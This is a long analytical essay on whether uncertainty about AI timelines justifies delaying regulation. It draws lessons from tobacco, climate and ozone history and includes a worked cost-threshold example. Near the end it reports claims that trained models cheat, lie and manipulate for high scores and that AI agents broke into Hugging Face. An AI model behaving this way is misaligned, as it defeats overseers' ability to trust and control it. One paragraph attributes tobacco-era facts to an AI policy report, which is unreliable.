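Doctors suspected that cigarettes were harmful well before the tobacco industry organised a response. Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, compared lung cancer patients with other patients and found more heavy smokers among those with cancer. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate.

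These studies were observational, and they could not show how smoke caused tumours. A sceptic could still suggest that smokers differed from other people in some way that also made them prone to cancer. That became harder to believe in 1953, when researchers produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on their skin.

In late 1953 the tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and devised a public relations plan. A federal judge later identified this as the start of a conspiracy (CNNMoney, 2006). John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, persuaded the executives that they would do better to fund science than to shun it. On 4 January 1954 their new Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. In TIRC's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), the companies said that research indicated many possible causes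 of lung cancer, that the authorities disagreed about the cause, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They said that over 300 years critics had blamed tobacco for practically every human disease and had dropped the charges one by one for lack of evidence. They also said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promised to pay for research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity".

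Parts of this were defensible in January 1954, since some respected scientists doubted the link. But the companies were already privately funding research that supported the link, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Their public position also barely changed as the evidence grew, which is hard to explain as honest doubt. California's governor had requested the report in the month he vetoed SB 1047, and Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, also led the 2024 paper that called for a high evidentiary standard.

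In 1957 US Surgeon General Leroy Burney said growing evidence showed that "excessive" smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. He later dropped the word "excessive", according to AJMC's *Surgeon General's Smoking and Health Turns 50*. On 11 January 1964 his successor, Luther Terry, published the findings of a ten-member committee that had studied the question for fourteen months. It concluded that smoking was "causally related to lung cancer in men" and that its effect far outweighed all other factors, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*.

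The first federal rule followed in 1966 and required each packet to carry one line warning that smoking may be hazardous. The companies had lobbied for that warning and against stronger ones, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every packet. The federal rule then overrode the states' attempts to do more.

Two internal documents show how people in the tobacco industry understood their own strategy. In 1969 someone at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson proposed answering the industry's critics in cigarette advertisements, and wrote that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and to establish a controversy. The passage is reproduced on SourceWatch's wiki page *Smoking and Health Proposal*. On 1 May 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, told its president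 that for nearly twenty years the industry had followed "a holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". SourceWatch also quotes him as saying that the strategy included encouraging "objective scientific research as the only way to resolve the question of health hazard". On its own, that phrase reads like a sincere call for evidence-based policy.

On 17 August 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler found the major tobacco companies liable under the civil racketeering law. She wrote that after 1964 they had continued "to falsely deny and distort the serious health effects of smoking", and that as late as 2005 they still did not publicly admit what they had recognised internally decades earlier. They had also known that nicotine was addictive and denied it. According to Tompkins County's press release on the ruling, *US Cigarette Companies Liable for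 Violating Federal Anti-Racketeering Statute*, the companies feared regulation, lawsuits from sick smokers, a loss of social acceptability and, ultimately, lost profits. In 2009 an appeals court upheld the finding of liability against every defendant except two industry bodies that Kessler's order had disbanded (Tobacco Control Laws, *United States v. Philip Morris USA*, 2009).

The tobacco companies faced consequences only decades later. In 1998 the four largest settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of 200 to 240 billion dollars over the first 25 years. In Kessler's case, health groups proposed anti-smoking programmes worth up to 108 billion dollars. She refused because an appeals court had limited her to preventing future fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She did order the companies to publish corrections,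 which ran in 2017 and 2018, more than sixty years after the Frank Statement, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

By then the companies were also using doubt as a defence in court. Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007) reports a talk in which the Stanford historian Robert Proctor said the industry now claimed that everyone had known smoking was bad but nobody had proof. By that argument, smokers who fell ill had only themselves to blame. Kessler had already asked why the companies had kept denying the harm if everybody knew about it.

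### Climate change and the range that did not narrow

The oil industry's early climate research predicted damage that no one could yet point to, so it is closer to the AI debate than tobacco is. In 1968 the Stanford Research Institute told the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's US trade association, that rising carbon dioxide would raise global temperatures and might melt ice caps and raise sea levels.

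In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the projections that Exxon's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. They found that between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate. On average, Exxon's scientists expected about 0.2 °C of warming per decade, in line with academic and government projections at the time. They also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000.

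The industry said something very different in public. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published *Two Energy Futures*, a booklet that gave an optimistic picture of growing fossil-fuel use and misrepresented the views of prominent scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan. Six months earlier, Bommasani and colleagues write, a Stanford engineer named John Laurmann had warned an industry task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". ExxonMobil also publicly described climate projections as uncertain or speculative.

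ExxonMobil denies that it hid what it knew, and some of its scientists did publish their projections in journals. No one could have known in 1980 how accurate the projections would be. But the company knew that its own scientists largely agreed with outside ones, and its public statements gave the opposite impression.

The pollster Frank Luntz was unusually open about the political strategy in a 2002 memo to US Republicans. He wrote that voters would change their views on global warming if they came to believe the science was settled, and advised politicians to keep "the lack of scientific certainty" at the centre of the debate. He also acknowledged that the scientific debate was closing against them.

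Governments had already rejected this reasoning in the 1992 UN climate convention. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty should not be used as a reason for postponing" precautionary measures, though these should be cost-effective. The rule excludes one argument for inaction but lets governments decide how much to do and how soon. Global emissions kept rising for decades afterward.

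If governments had waited for scientists to narrow their estimates of climate sensitivity, they would have waited about forty years. Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences put it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) raised the lower end to 2 °C in 2007 but returned to the 1979 range in 2013, after 34 years of satellite measurements and much faster computers. The IPCC narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C only in 2021. Between 1979 and 2021 the concentration of carbon dioxide rose from about 337 to about 416 parts per million.

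In those years scientists learned, among other things, that people were causing most of the measured warming. The case for action became much stronger, but the best-known range stayed just as wide. The same could happen to legislators who wait for AGI forecasts to converge. One difference is that AGI forecasts will eventually be tested, because either AGI will arrive or the early dates will pass. But if AGI arrives on one of the early dates, the range will narrow too late for anyone to prepare.

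### Why a demand for certainty favours delay

The sociologists William Freudenburg, Robert Gramling and Debra Davidson explained how the tactic works in *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)* (2008). Scientific findings are mostly probabilistic and leave some ambiguity, so if opponents of regulation can persuade an agency to wait until the evidence is beyond doubt, they can defeat or postpone most rules, sometimes for decades. They need only keep the scientific argument unresolved, and those who profit from the status quo continue to do so during the delay.

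A demand for certainty can prevent action even when the evidence clearly points to harm. Suppose an agency is considering ten chemicals, and the evidence gives each an 80% chance of causing cancer. If the agency acts only when it is 95% sure, it will restrict none of them, although about eight probably cause cancer. If it acts whenever harm is more likely than not, it will restrict all ten and be wrong about roughly two. Which policy is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, but an agency that demands certainty chooses the first policy without comparing those harms.

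*The science of spin* defines "manufactured doubt" as the deliberate misrepresentation of knowable facts, and gives examples from American football (on brain injuries) and the makers of asbestos, opioids and the insecticide DDT. But a company that asks for certainty when the doubt is real will gain just as much time. This matters for AI because the spread of forecasts, such as the gap between 2027 and 2050, is real.

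The status quo is sometimes regulation. Most countries ban a new medicine until its maker has shown that it is safe, and demanding certainty in such cases keeps useful drugs from patients and protects companies that sell older ones. Freudenburg and his co-authors therefore wanted burdens of proof to be clear and apply evenly to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor meet at least the first condition, since they say openly that the burden falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom.

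### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have sometimes acted before the science was settled. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Manufacturers objected that this was only a theory. In 1985 British researchers reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which existing models had not predicted. Scientists then disagreed about whether CFCs, air movements or the solar cycle had caused it.

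Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Research aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements over Antarctica that month, and the expert panel that confirmed the role of CFCs did not report until March 1988.

The first version of the treaty only required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999, and it required all parties to review the limits regularly as new evidence emerged. In 1990, once the evidence was stronger, they agreed to phase CFCs out completely. If the theory had turned out to be wrong, they could have relaxed the limits after spending fairly little. The treaty was close to the kind of easily corrected choice that Collingridge recommended.

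Casper and colleagues quote Oreskes and Conway's observation that, with both ozone depletion and global warming, people looked for damage because it had been predicted. A government that refused to take predictions seriously would have had less reason to fund the search for evidence.

However, ozone was an unusually favourable case. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them expected to profit from selling substitutes. Consumers hardly noticed the change. A few companies also lead in AI, but a restriction on their most capable models could hurt their customers much more, because no substitute would do the same work.

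### Signs of the same tactic in AI policy

Casper and colleagues quote three similar statements and ask readers to guess who made them. A cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965 wanted no action without "reasonably positive evidence". In a 1990 paper on climate change, Fred Singer considered the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In a 2024 letter against SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that the risks might justify a precaution but that "current evidence suggests otherwise".

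The passages are hard to tell apart, partly because Casper and his co-authors removed the words that would reveal the subject. The exercise shows that people have made the same argument about different risks, but not that the argument was equally wrong each time. By 1965 a government committee had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas in 2024 no comparable body had concluded that AI was likely to cause a catastrophe.

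Casado's argument about GPT-2 also has a precedent in the Frank Statement, in which tobacco companies cited 300 years of abandoned accusations against their product. The earlier accusations may well have been false, but that was not evidence about whether smoking causes lung cancer.

Casper and his co-authors' most pointed accusation concerns conflicts of interest. They say that five of the seventeen academics who called for a high evidentiary standard had commercial affiliations that their paper did not disclose. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks, Together AI and World Labs. In October 2024 the academics added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not say what they were. Readers should have had that information, because future rules could affect those companies. It is less clear that the affiliations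 shaped the advice. When the group published again in July 2025, they disclosed many of their commercial ties and asked governments to require more transparency from major AI companies, which people who wanted only to protect those companies would be unlikely to recommend.

Commercial money also reaches much of the academic research that policymakers rely on. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites earlier studies on this. One, covering a few prestigious universities, found that 88% of faculty working on AI, and 97% of those working on ethics, had at some point received money from large technology companies or worked for them. Another found that AI papers written entirely in industry were about 73% more likely to be highly cited than papers written entirely in universities. The first study's criterion is loose, since it counts a researcher who won a small award years ago the same as one whose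 whole laboratory depends on Google. Still, Hiscott notes that studies in other fields have found a strong correlation between industry funding and results that favour the industry.

Lobbying is another similarity. In June 2023 TIME magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act while its chief executive was publicly calling for regulation. This is some evidence that an AI company's public statements can be a poor guide to what it asks for in private. But OpenAI was arguing about which systems the law should treat as high-risk, and companies in every industry have disputes over the scope of rules.

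### What commenters tell US regulators

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested one version of the tobacco comparison. When a US agency considers a new rule, it usually invites written comments from the public. Legal scholars have worried about "information capture", in which companies gain control over an agency's decisions by submitting more technical information than others can match.

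The researchers collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They used a language model to extract the sources cited in each comment, then compared different kinds of commenters, adjusting for comment length. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

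About half of the comments from businesses cited the commenter's own work, which was not unusual compared with other groups. Across all groups, 38 commenters made more than half of the self-citations, and civil society organisations were the largest group among them.

Tran and colleagues conclude that the comments alone give little support to the theory of information capture. They also say that the thin evidence from businesses "conflicts deeply" with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delaying tactic.

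The first conclusion is better supported than the second. The "business" category covers every kind of company that commented, so the companies that supplied few sources may not be the ones that demanded evidence. The data do not show whether a comment supported or opposed a rule. A company may also leave the citations to its trade association, and these associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Source counts also do not measure quality. The study does make it less likely that AI companies are submitting large amounts of one-sided science to regulators through such comments, as critics would expect if the companies were closely copying the tobacco industry.

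Public comments are only one channel of influence, and perhaps a minor one. Tran and her co-authors cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. They also note that industry has far greater advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, which their data don't cover.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

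In 1954 researchers could count people dying of lung cancer, whereas there are no deaths to count from AGI because it does not exist. This difference weakens the comparison with tobacco, but it matters much less for climate, since the oil industry's scientists were also predicting harm that had yet to happen. They could rely on well-tested physics, however, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI has no equivalent theory. Bommasani and colleagues reply in the California report that evidence can include modelling and experiments as well as observed harm. They give the example of a nuclear weapon, which nobody has to see explode to predict that it would do great damage. That prediction also rests on strong theory, so the example does not fully answer the objection.

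Many people who doubt that AI will soon be dangerous have nothing to gain from saying so. The superforecasters who considered extinction very unlikely were not defending a product. Some people who warn of danger do stand to gain, because AI safety researchers depend on funders who take the risk seriously. AI companies can also benefit when the public believes their systems will soon be enormously powerful.

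The greatest difference is in how AI companies behave. Before the lawsuits, tobacco companies publicly denied dangers that they recognised internally, whereas several AI companies publicly forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon and warn that it carries serious risks. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to gain that ability soon. The following month Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on AI safety, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to coordinate on the pace of progress.

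These statements do not show that the companies are disclosing everything. In a 2024 index, fourteen major AI developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models after release. Hiscott also mentions a cynical explanation for the warnings, that companies may be emphasising how dangerous and difficult the technology is in order to persuade regulators that only the companies can manage it. A call for national rules is also ambiguous, because a weak national rule can prevent states from adopting stronger ones, as happened with the tobacco warnings of 1966. OpenAI's proposal could protect the public or the company, depending on what the rules require and which state laws they replace.

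AI companies and their investors disagree about regulation. Andreessen Horowitz opposes most new rules, while OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed some. A critic who accuses "the industry" of using uncertainty to delay policy therefore needs to name the company and the statement. To make the case as strong as the one against tobacco, the critic would need internal documents showing that a company expected dangerous capabilities soon while it told legislators they were far off. Whistleblower protections would make such documents more likely to surface, if they exist.

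Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies. They note that many AI companies have published safety frameworks, but write that only time will show whether the companies act on them. They conclude from both histories that governments should be able to check what companies say about their own products. They recommend public disclosure, independent testing and protection for whistleblowers. These measures are mostly process regulation, and they make sense whether or not a company is lying.

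The report's other main case study shows that governments can miss an opportunity even when nobody misleads them. Researchers published warnings about computer security in the 1970s, when the internet's forerunner was still a government project. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. The courts convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and they became much harder to remove once the internet was a commercial network with many owners.

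The report also gives examples of regulation that worked, though slowly. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968, after opposition from carmakers. In 1984 most Americans still opposed laws requiring them to wear one. Bommasani and his co-authors think society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI. That judgement depends on AI timelines, so someone who expects AGI in the second half of the century could accept the history and still see no hurry.

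### Bad motives and bad arguments

A person with a bad motive can still make a good argument. In the late 1950s, the statistician Ronald Fisher, who advised the tobacco industry, suggested that the same genes might make people both want to smoke and develop lung cancer. If so, smokers would have more lung cancer even if smoking were harmless. The objection was logically sound, and the fact that the industry paid him did not refute it.

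In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues answered Fisher's argument that a hidden factor, such as a gene, could explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. To account for all of that difference, a hidden factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found one. This answer holds regardless of Fisher's connection with the tobacco industry.

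The argument for delaying policy because of uncertainty assumes that the facts are not yet known and that better evidence will arrive in time to be useful. Both assumptions were false when tobacco companies made the argument after 1964. Scientists already knew that smoking caused lung cancer, and people were dying in the meantime. For AGI, the first assumption is true. The argument may still fail, but critics have to show where, for instance by showing that the necessary measures take longer to prepare than the early forecasts allow.

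Motives matter when the audience has to take a claim on trust. A legislator can check Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning about forecasts without knowing anything about them, but cannot check a company's claim that its unpublished tests found nothing alarming. It is therefore reasonable to ask what the company stands to lose. The same applies to a company that says its unreleased model is too dangerous for competitors to build.

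S. J. Green, who was head of research at British American Tobacco and helped to run its campaign of denial, later turned against it. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Casper and colleagues, that demanding scientific proof always leads to delay and is "usually the first reaction of the guilty". But innocent people ask for proof too, so the request alone is a poor sign of guilt. Whether someone supports more research doesn't help much either, since the tobacco companies promised research in 1954 and paid for it for decades.

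Asking what finding would change the person's mind is more revealing. Panzer's holding strategy included no such finding, and the 1964 report did not change it. Casado named the early internet's worms as the kind of risk that would count, but he did not say how to recognise the equivalent in AI or how much harm it would have to do before it counted.

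## The case that uncertainty calls for earlier action

Some people see the disagreement among forecasters, which others cite as a reason to wait, as a reason to act earlier. They argue that anyone unsure when AI will cross a dangerous capability threshold has to give some probability to dates only a few years away. Protective measures take time to set up, so a government that starts when the danger is obvious will finish too late. They also argue that acting late may do far more harm than acting early. A testing institute that opens ten years too soon wastes some money on salaries, while one that opens a year too late may miss the systems it was meant to test.

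The philosopher Toby Ord makes this case in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He thinks nobody should hold either "short" or "long" timelines, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to trust a narrow range. His median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He warns that ministers who hear about such a wide range may simply pick the date they like best. He compares them to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't erupt, because the experts find that outcome credible too.

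The mayor has an advantage over a minister responsible for AI, because everyone agrees that moving people away from a volcano protects them. The comparison is a good reason not to plan around the most convenient date, but it doesn't help anyone choose a measure. The argument also works only if the range of dates describes a single event. Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 exists because forecasters are dating different milestones, and that part is no reason to expect any milestone sooner.

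### The argument in climate research

Climate researchers made a similar argument mathematically years earlier. Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) showed in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* that if each additional degree of warming does more harm than the one before (a convex damage function), greater uncertainty about how much the planet will warm always means greater expected damage.

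Suppose damage equals the square of the warming. If warming will certainly be 3 °C, the damage is 9. If it is equally likely to be 1.5 °C or 4.5 °C, the damage is either 2.25 or 20.25, for an average of 11.25. Average warming is the same in both cases, but expected damage is 25% higher in the second because the bad outcome adds more harm than the good outcome avoids. The evidence also leaves more room for very high warming than for very low warming, as dana1981 (2014) explained in *The climate change uncertainty monster*, an account of the research for general readers.

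The second part of *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* found in simulations that greater uncertainty made a given effort to cut emissions more likely to miss a target such as 2 °C. The paper concluded that any appeal to uncertainty implies a stronger need to cut emissions. This means stronger than if scientists were surer of the outcome, so it does not establish how much a government should spend.

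The economist Martin Weitzman went further in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). When researchers have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, they can't rule out extreme ones, and the probabilities may fall only slowly as the outcomes get worse, which statisticians call a fat tail. If the harm grows as fast as its probability shrinks, the expected loss has no upper limit. For example, if a loss of 1 has probability 1/2, a loss of 2 has probability 1/4, a loss of 4 has probability 1/8, and so on, each possibility adds 1/2 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit.

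Weitzman called his result a "dismal theorem". He took it as a warning that a cost-benefit analysis of climate change may depend almost entirely on its assumptions about the worst outcomes. He didn't recommend unlimited spending. The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about the tail and about how strongly people want to avoid extreme losses.

Neither result carries over directly to AI timelines. Weitzman's theorem could apply to how much harm AI might do, but not to how soon it might arrive, because AI cannot arrive earlier than today and the early end of a forecast range is therefore bounded. Lewandowsky and colleagues' result would apply if each additional year before AI arrived reduced the harm by less than the year before. That is plausible for general preparation, such as training experts, but not for a measure with a deadline. A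 rule that takes effect a month after a disaster prevents none of it, and a rule that is ten years early prevents no more than one that is ready on the day.

### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering a rule that costs 10 units and takes two years to put in place. There is a 20% chance that the danger the rule addresses is real. If it is, and advanced AI arrives before the rule is in force, society loses L units. A year of study would reveal whether the danger is real. The government can adopt the rule now, or study for a year and adopt it only if the danger is real.

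Forecasters expect advanced AI in about ten years. The arrival time follows a lognormal distribution with a median of ten years, so its logarithm follows a bell curve and late dates have a longer tail than early ones. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5, the 80% range is about 5 to 19 years. If it is 1.0, the range is about 3 to 36 years.

Let F(t) be the probability that AI arrives within t years. If the government acts now, it pays 10 for certain and leaves society exposed for two years, so its expected cost is

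10 + 0.2 × L × F(2).

If it waits, it has only a 20% chance of paying for the rule, but society is exposed for three years. The expected cost is then

2 + 0.2 × L × F(3).

Acting now is cheaper when

L > 8 / (0.2 × [F(3) − F(2)]) = 40 / [F(3) − F(2)].

Acting now rather than waiting affects whether the rule is in time only if AI arrives in the third year. If AI arrives sooner, the rule is too late either way, and if it arrives later, the rule is in time either way. Under the narrow range, the probability of arrival in the third year is about 0.74%, so acting now is better only if L exceeds about 5,400. Under the wide range, the probability is about 6.1%, and the threshold falls to about 660.

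To justify acting now, the harm has to be about 540 times the cost of the rule if the forecast range is narrow, but only 66 times if it is wide. A $100 billion disaster would therefore justify a $1 billion rule now with the wide range but not with the narrow one. The median forecast is ten years in both cases, so an official who heard only the median would miss the difference.

### What the result depends on

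The example rests on several assumptions that a real government could not make. The table shows how large L must be when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Change to the example | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,400 | 660 |
| The rule prevents only half of the loss | 10,800 | 1,300 |
| The study has a one-in-four chance of settling the question, and the government adopts the rule if it doesn't | 1,400 | 170 |
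| The study takes five years | 170 | 130 |
| The rule costs 10 a year for twenty years and nobody can repeal it | 108,000 | 13,200 |
| The rule takes five years to put in place | 570 | 660 |

The less effective a rule is, the larger the danger must be to justify it, and no danger justifies a rule that does nothing. Uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive is therefore not enough to justify acting early without some knowledge of what would help.

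The original example makes waiting more attractive by assuming that a single year of study settles the question completely. If the study will probably fail, the government has less to gain from it and should act at a much lower threshold. If the study takes five years, the width of the range hardly matters, because the rule would be seven years away and AI has a substantial chance of arriving by then under both ranges.

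The ability to repeal a rule matters even more than the width of the range. With the wide range, a rule that costs 10 a year and cannot be repealed for twenty years is justified only if the loss is at least about 13,200. If legislators could repeal it as soon as the study found no danger, acting early would cost only one additional year of payments, and the threshold would be about 830. The difference is sixteenfold, compared with eightfold from changing the width of the range in the original example.

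The last row goes against the argument for early action. When the rule takes five years to put in place, the decisive year is the sixth. The narrow range, which is more concentrated around ten years, gives that year slightly more probability than the wide range does, so here greater certainty favours acting early. Extreme uncertainty can also weaken the case. If the spread in the original example rises to 3.0, the threshold goes back up to about 830, because much of the probability moves into the first two years, when no new rule could be ready. Sarma and colleagues accept that many preparations would be too late under the shortest credible timelines, and recommend starting at once with the quickest ones.

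For uncertainty to justify earlier action, the range also has to widen at the early end. Suppose forecasters keep the early half of the narrow range but become much less sure about the late half, so that the 80% range becomes 5 to 36 years. The probability that AGI arrives in the third year does not change, and the threshold stays at 5,400, so the added doubt about later dates is no reason to act sooner.

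Fitting the same kind of curve to the early half of Ord's range gives a threshold of about 780. The range from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts is also very wide, but most of it lies far in the future, so the same calculation gives roughly 6,300. The comparison is rough because the two forecasts describe different milestones. A government that trusted both equally would average their probabilities for the third year and get a threshold of about 1,400, much closer to Ord's figure. Disagreement between experts therefore favours earlier action if some credible experts expect advanced AI soon. An official who dismisses those experts has to explain why their forecasts deserve almost no weight.

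### Whether the answers will come in time

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects several fundamental debates about AI safety to stay open until it is too late to change course. Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and is now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, makes this argument in a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (Irving, 2026). He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%, a rough figure meant to convey that these debates are unresolved. He believes that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and he wants AI development to pause now.

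In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said that a careful analysis would probably find that the best time to slow down has already passed. According to Reed, the interviewer, Irving expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If that is right, tests on today's models may be of little use in predicting how later ones will behave.

If Irving is right that study will settle nothing in time, waiting has no benefit in the worked example. A government that was going to adopt the rule anyway should do so immediately, and the rule would be worth adopting whenever L exceeded about 50. But the same ignorance weakens another part of his case, because researchers who cannot settle the basic questions about AI may also be unable to tell which rules would work. A 50% estimate that reflects unresolved debate is also the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor think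 governments should not act on.

Defenders of waiting can reply that they don't need a date if they will see the danger approaching. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' book about superintelligence, counters that nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. It argues that AI might become uncontrollable once it can automate all AI research, which could happen quietly inside a company. Human brains resemble chimpanzee brains but are about four times as large, and someone who looked only at the brains would have had trouble guessing which species would walk on the moon. This analogy makes a hidden threshold plausible but does not show that AI has one.

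Some evidence has arrived before any catastrophe. In lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI agency, argued that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) also discuss the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano thinks the attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted AI takeover would.

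If he has interpreted these events correctly, people can learn something important about the danger in time to respond. But researchers can show that models cheat without showing whether more capable models would try to seize power, or whether a particular rule would stop them.

Christiano thinks the world should probably slow AI development now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to stop later if necessary. Unlike the rule in the worked example, a slowdown would change when AI arrives. If it delayed every possible arrival date by a year, the government could spend that year studying the danger without exposing society to any additional risk. People would have to wait a year longer for AI's benefits, and every leading developer would have to take part. Irving doubts that a developer could usefully slow down alone, though he thinks an agreement between fewer than ten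 people might be enough.

### What the asymmetry of costs can justify

The third step of the argument, that acting too late is worse than acting too early, is the hardest to assess. Sarma and colleagues compare two scenarios. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050 and governments began preparing in the 2020s, the cost appears to be some early spending on technical staff, testing and monitoring, all of which would be useful anyway.

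That comparison favours early action partly because it considers only measures with small downsides. A strict rule might protect large companies from start-ups, discourage open models or stop people from using AI for defence. Sarma and colleagues add that these harms are easy to overlook, because "one cannot count the innovations that were never pursued", whereas a failure to prepare for a disaster would be obvious. The RAND review does not estimate the harm from either strict rules or a failure to prepare, and since language models drafted most of it, it is a better guide to the arguments than to how experts weigh them.

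A large enough disaster can also justify almost any expense. In the worked example, if L is ten million, acting now is better whenever AI has more than a 0.0004% chance of arriving in the third year. Nobody can estimate a probability that small. Someone who counts the lives of all future generations could make L larger still, which would justify every proposed precaution. The same reasoning would support both banning advanced AI and racing to build a safe version before anyone builds a dangerous one, so it can't help a government choose between them.

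Counting the catastrophic risks of acting as well as those of waiting limits the argument for early action. A restriction might contribute to a catastrophe, for example by leaving the technology to the least careful developers. Once these risks are counted, the argument is strongest for measures whose worst effects are small and known, such as hiring inspectors.

People often defend early action by appealing to the precautionary principle, which comes in weaker and stronger versions. The 1992 climate convention contains a weak version, under which uncertainty alone does not justify postponing cost-effective measures. A stronger version, which scientists and activists adopted at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998, places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a potentially harmful activity. A government following the weak version could still decide that a particular AI rule costs too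 much, while the strong version would require developers to show that a new model was safe before they built or released it.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every available choice, because precautions carry risks of their own. A country that gives up nuclear power to avoid accidents may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate, so the principle, applied consistently, forbids both options. In practice, people apply it only to the risks they notice. Sunstein did accept a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments also consider what the precautions would cost.

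Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* applies similar reasoning to AI. AI might help someone design a deadly virus, but it might also help scientists develop vaccines quickly, perhaps even a universal one. It could also help with asteroids, climate change and supply chain collapse, so a ban might block tools that people need to survive. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but a weaker one to a delay of a year or two. Most of those benefits would still be available later, although people could die in the meantime for want of a vaccine.

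Fear can also produce bad law. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* warns that frightened democracies may turn to emergency powers and suspend freedoms, then regret it when the fear fades. This risk is a good reason to reject some measures, but it can also be a reason to legislate early. Ord expects governments that wait until the uncertainty is gone to have time for little more than knee-jerk responses. A parliament with several years to debate a law can add limits and appeals that it might leave out during an emergency.

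Bad early rules may persist, and even good ones may become harmful as circumstances change. Ord points out that the leading companies, the core technologies and the balance of power between countries may all be different by 2035. His example is US restrictions on chip exports to China, which may be useful if transformative AI arrives soon. But by 2035 China would have had thirteen years to build its own chip industry, and the restrictions might have helped it to get ahead.

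Expiry dates are a partial remedy. A rule that lapses after three years unless legislators renew it is closer to the repealable rule in the worked example than to the permanent one. However, companies could lobby against each renewal, and a rule might lapse shortly before it was needed.

### Robust and timeline-contingent measures

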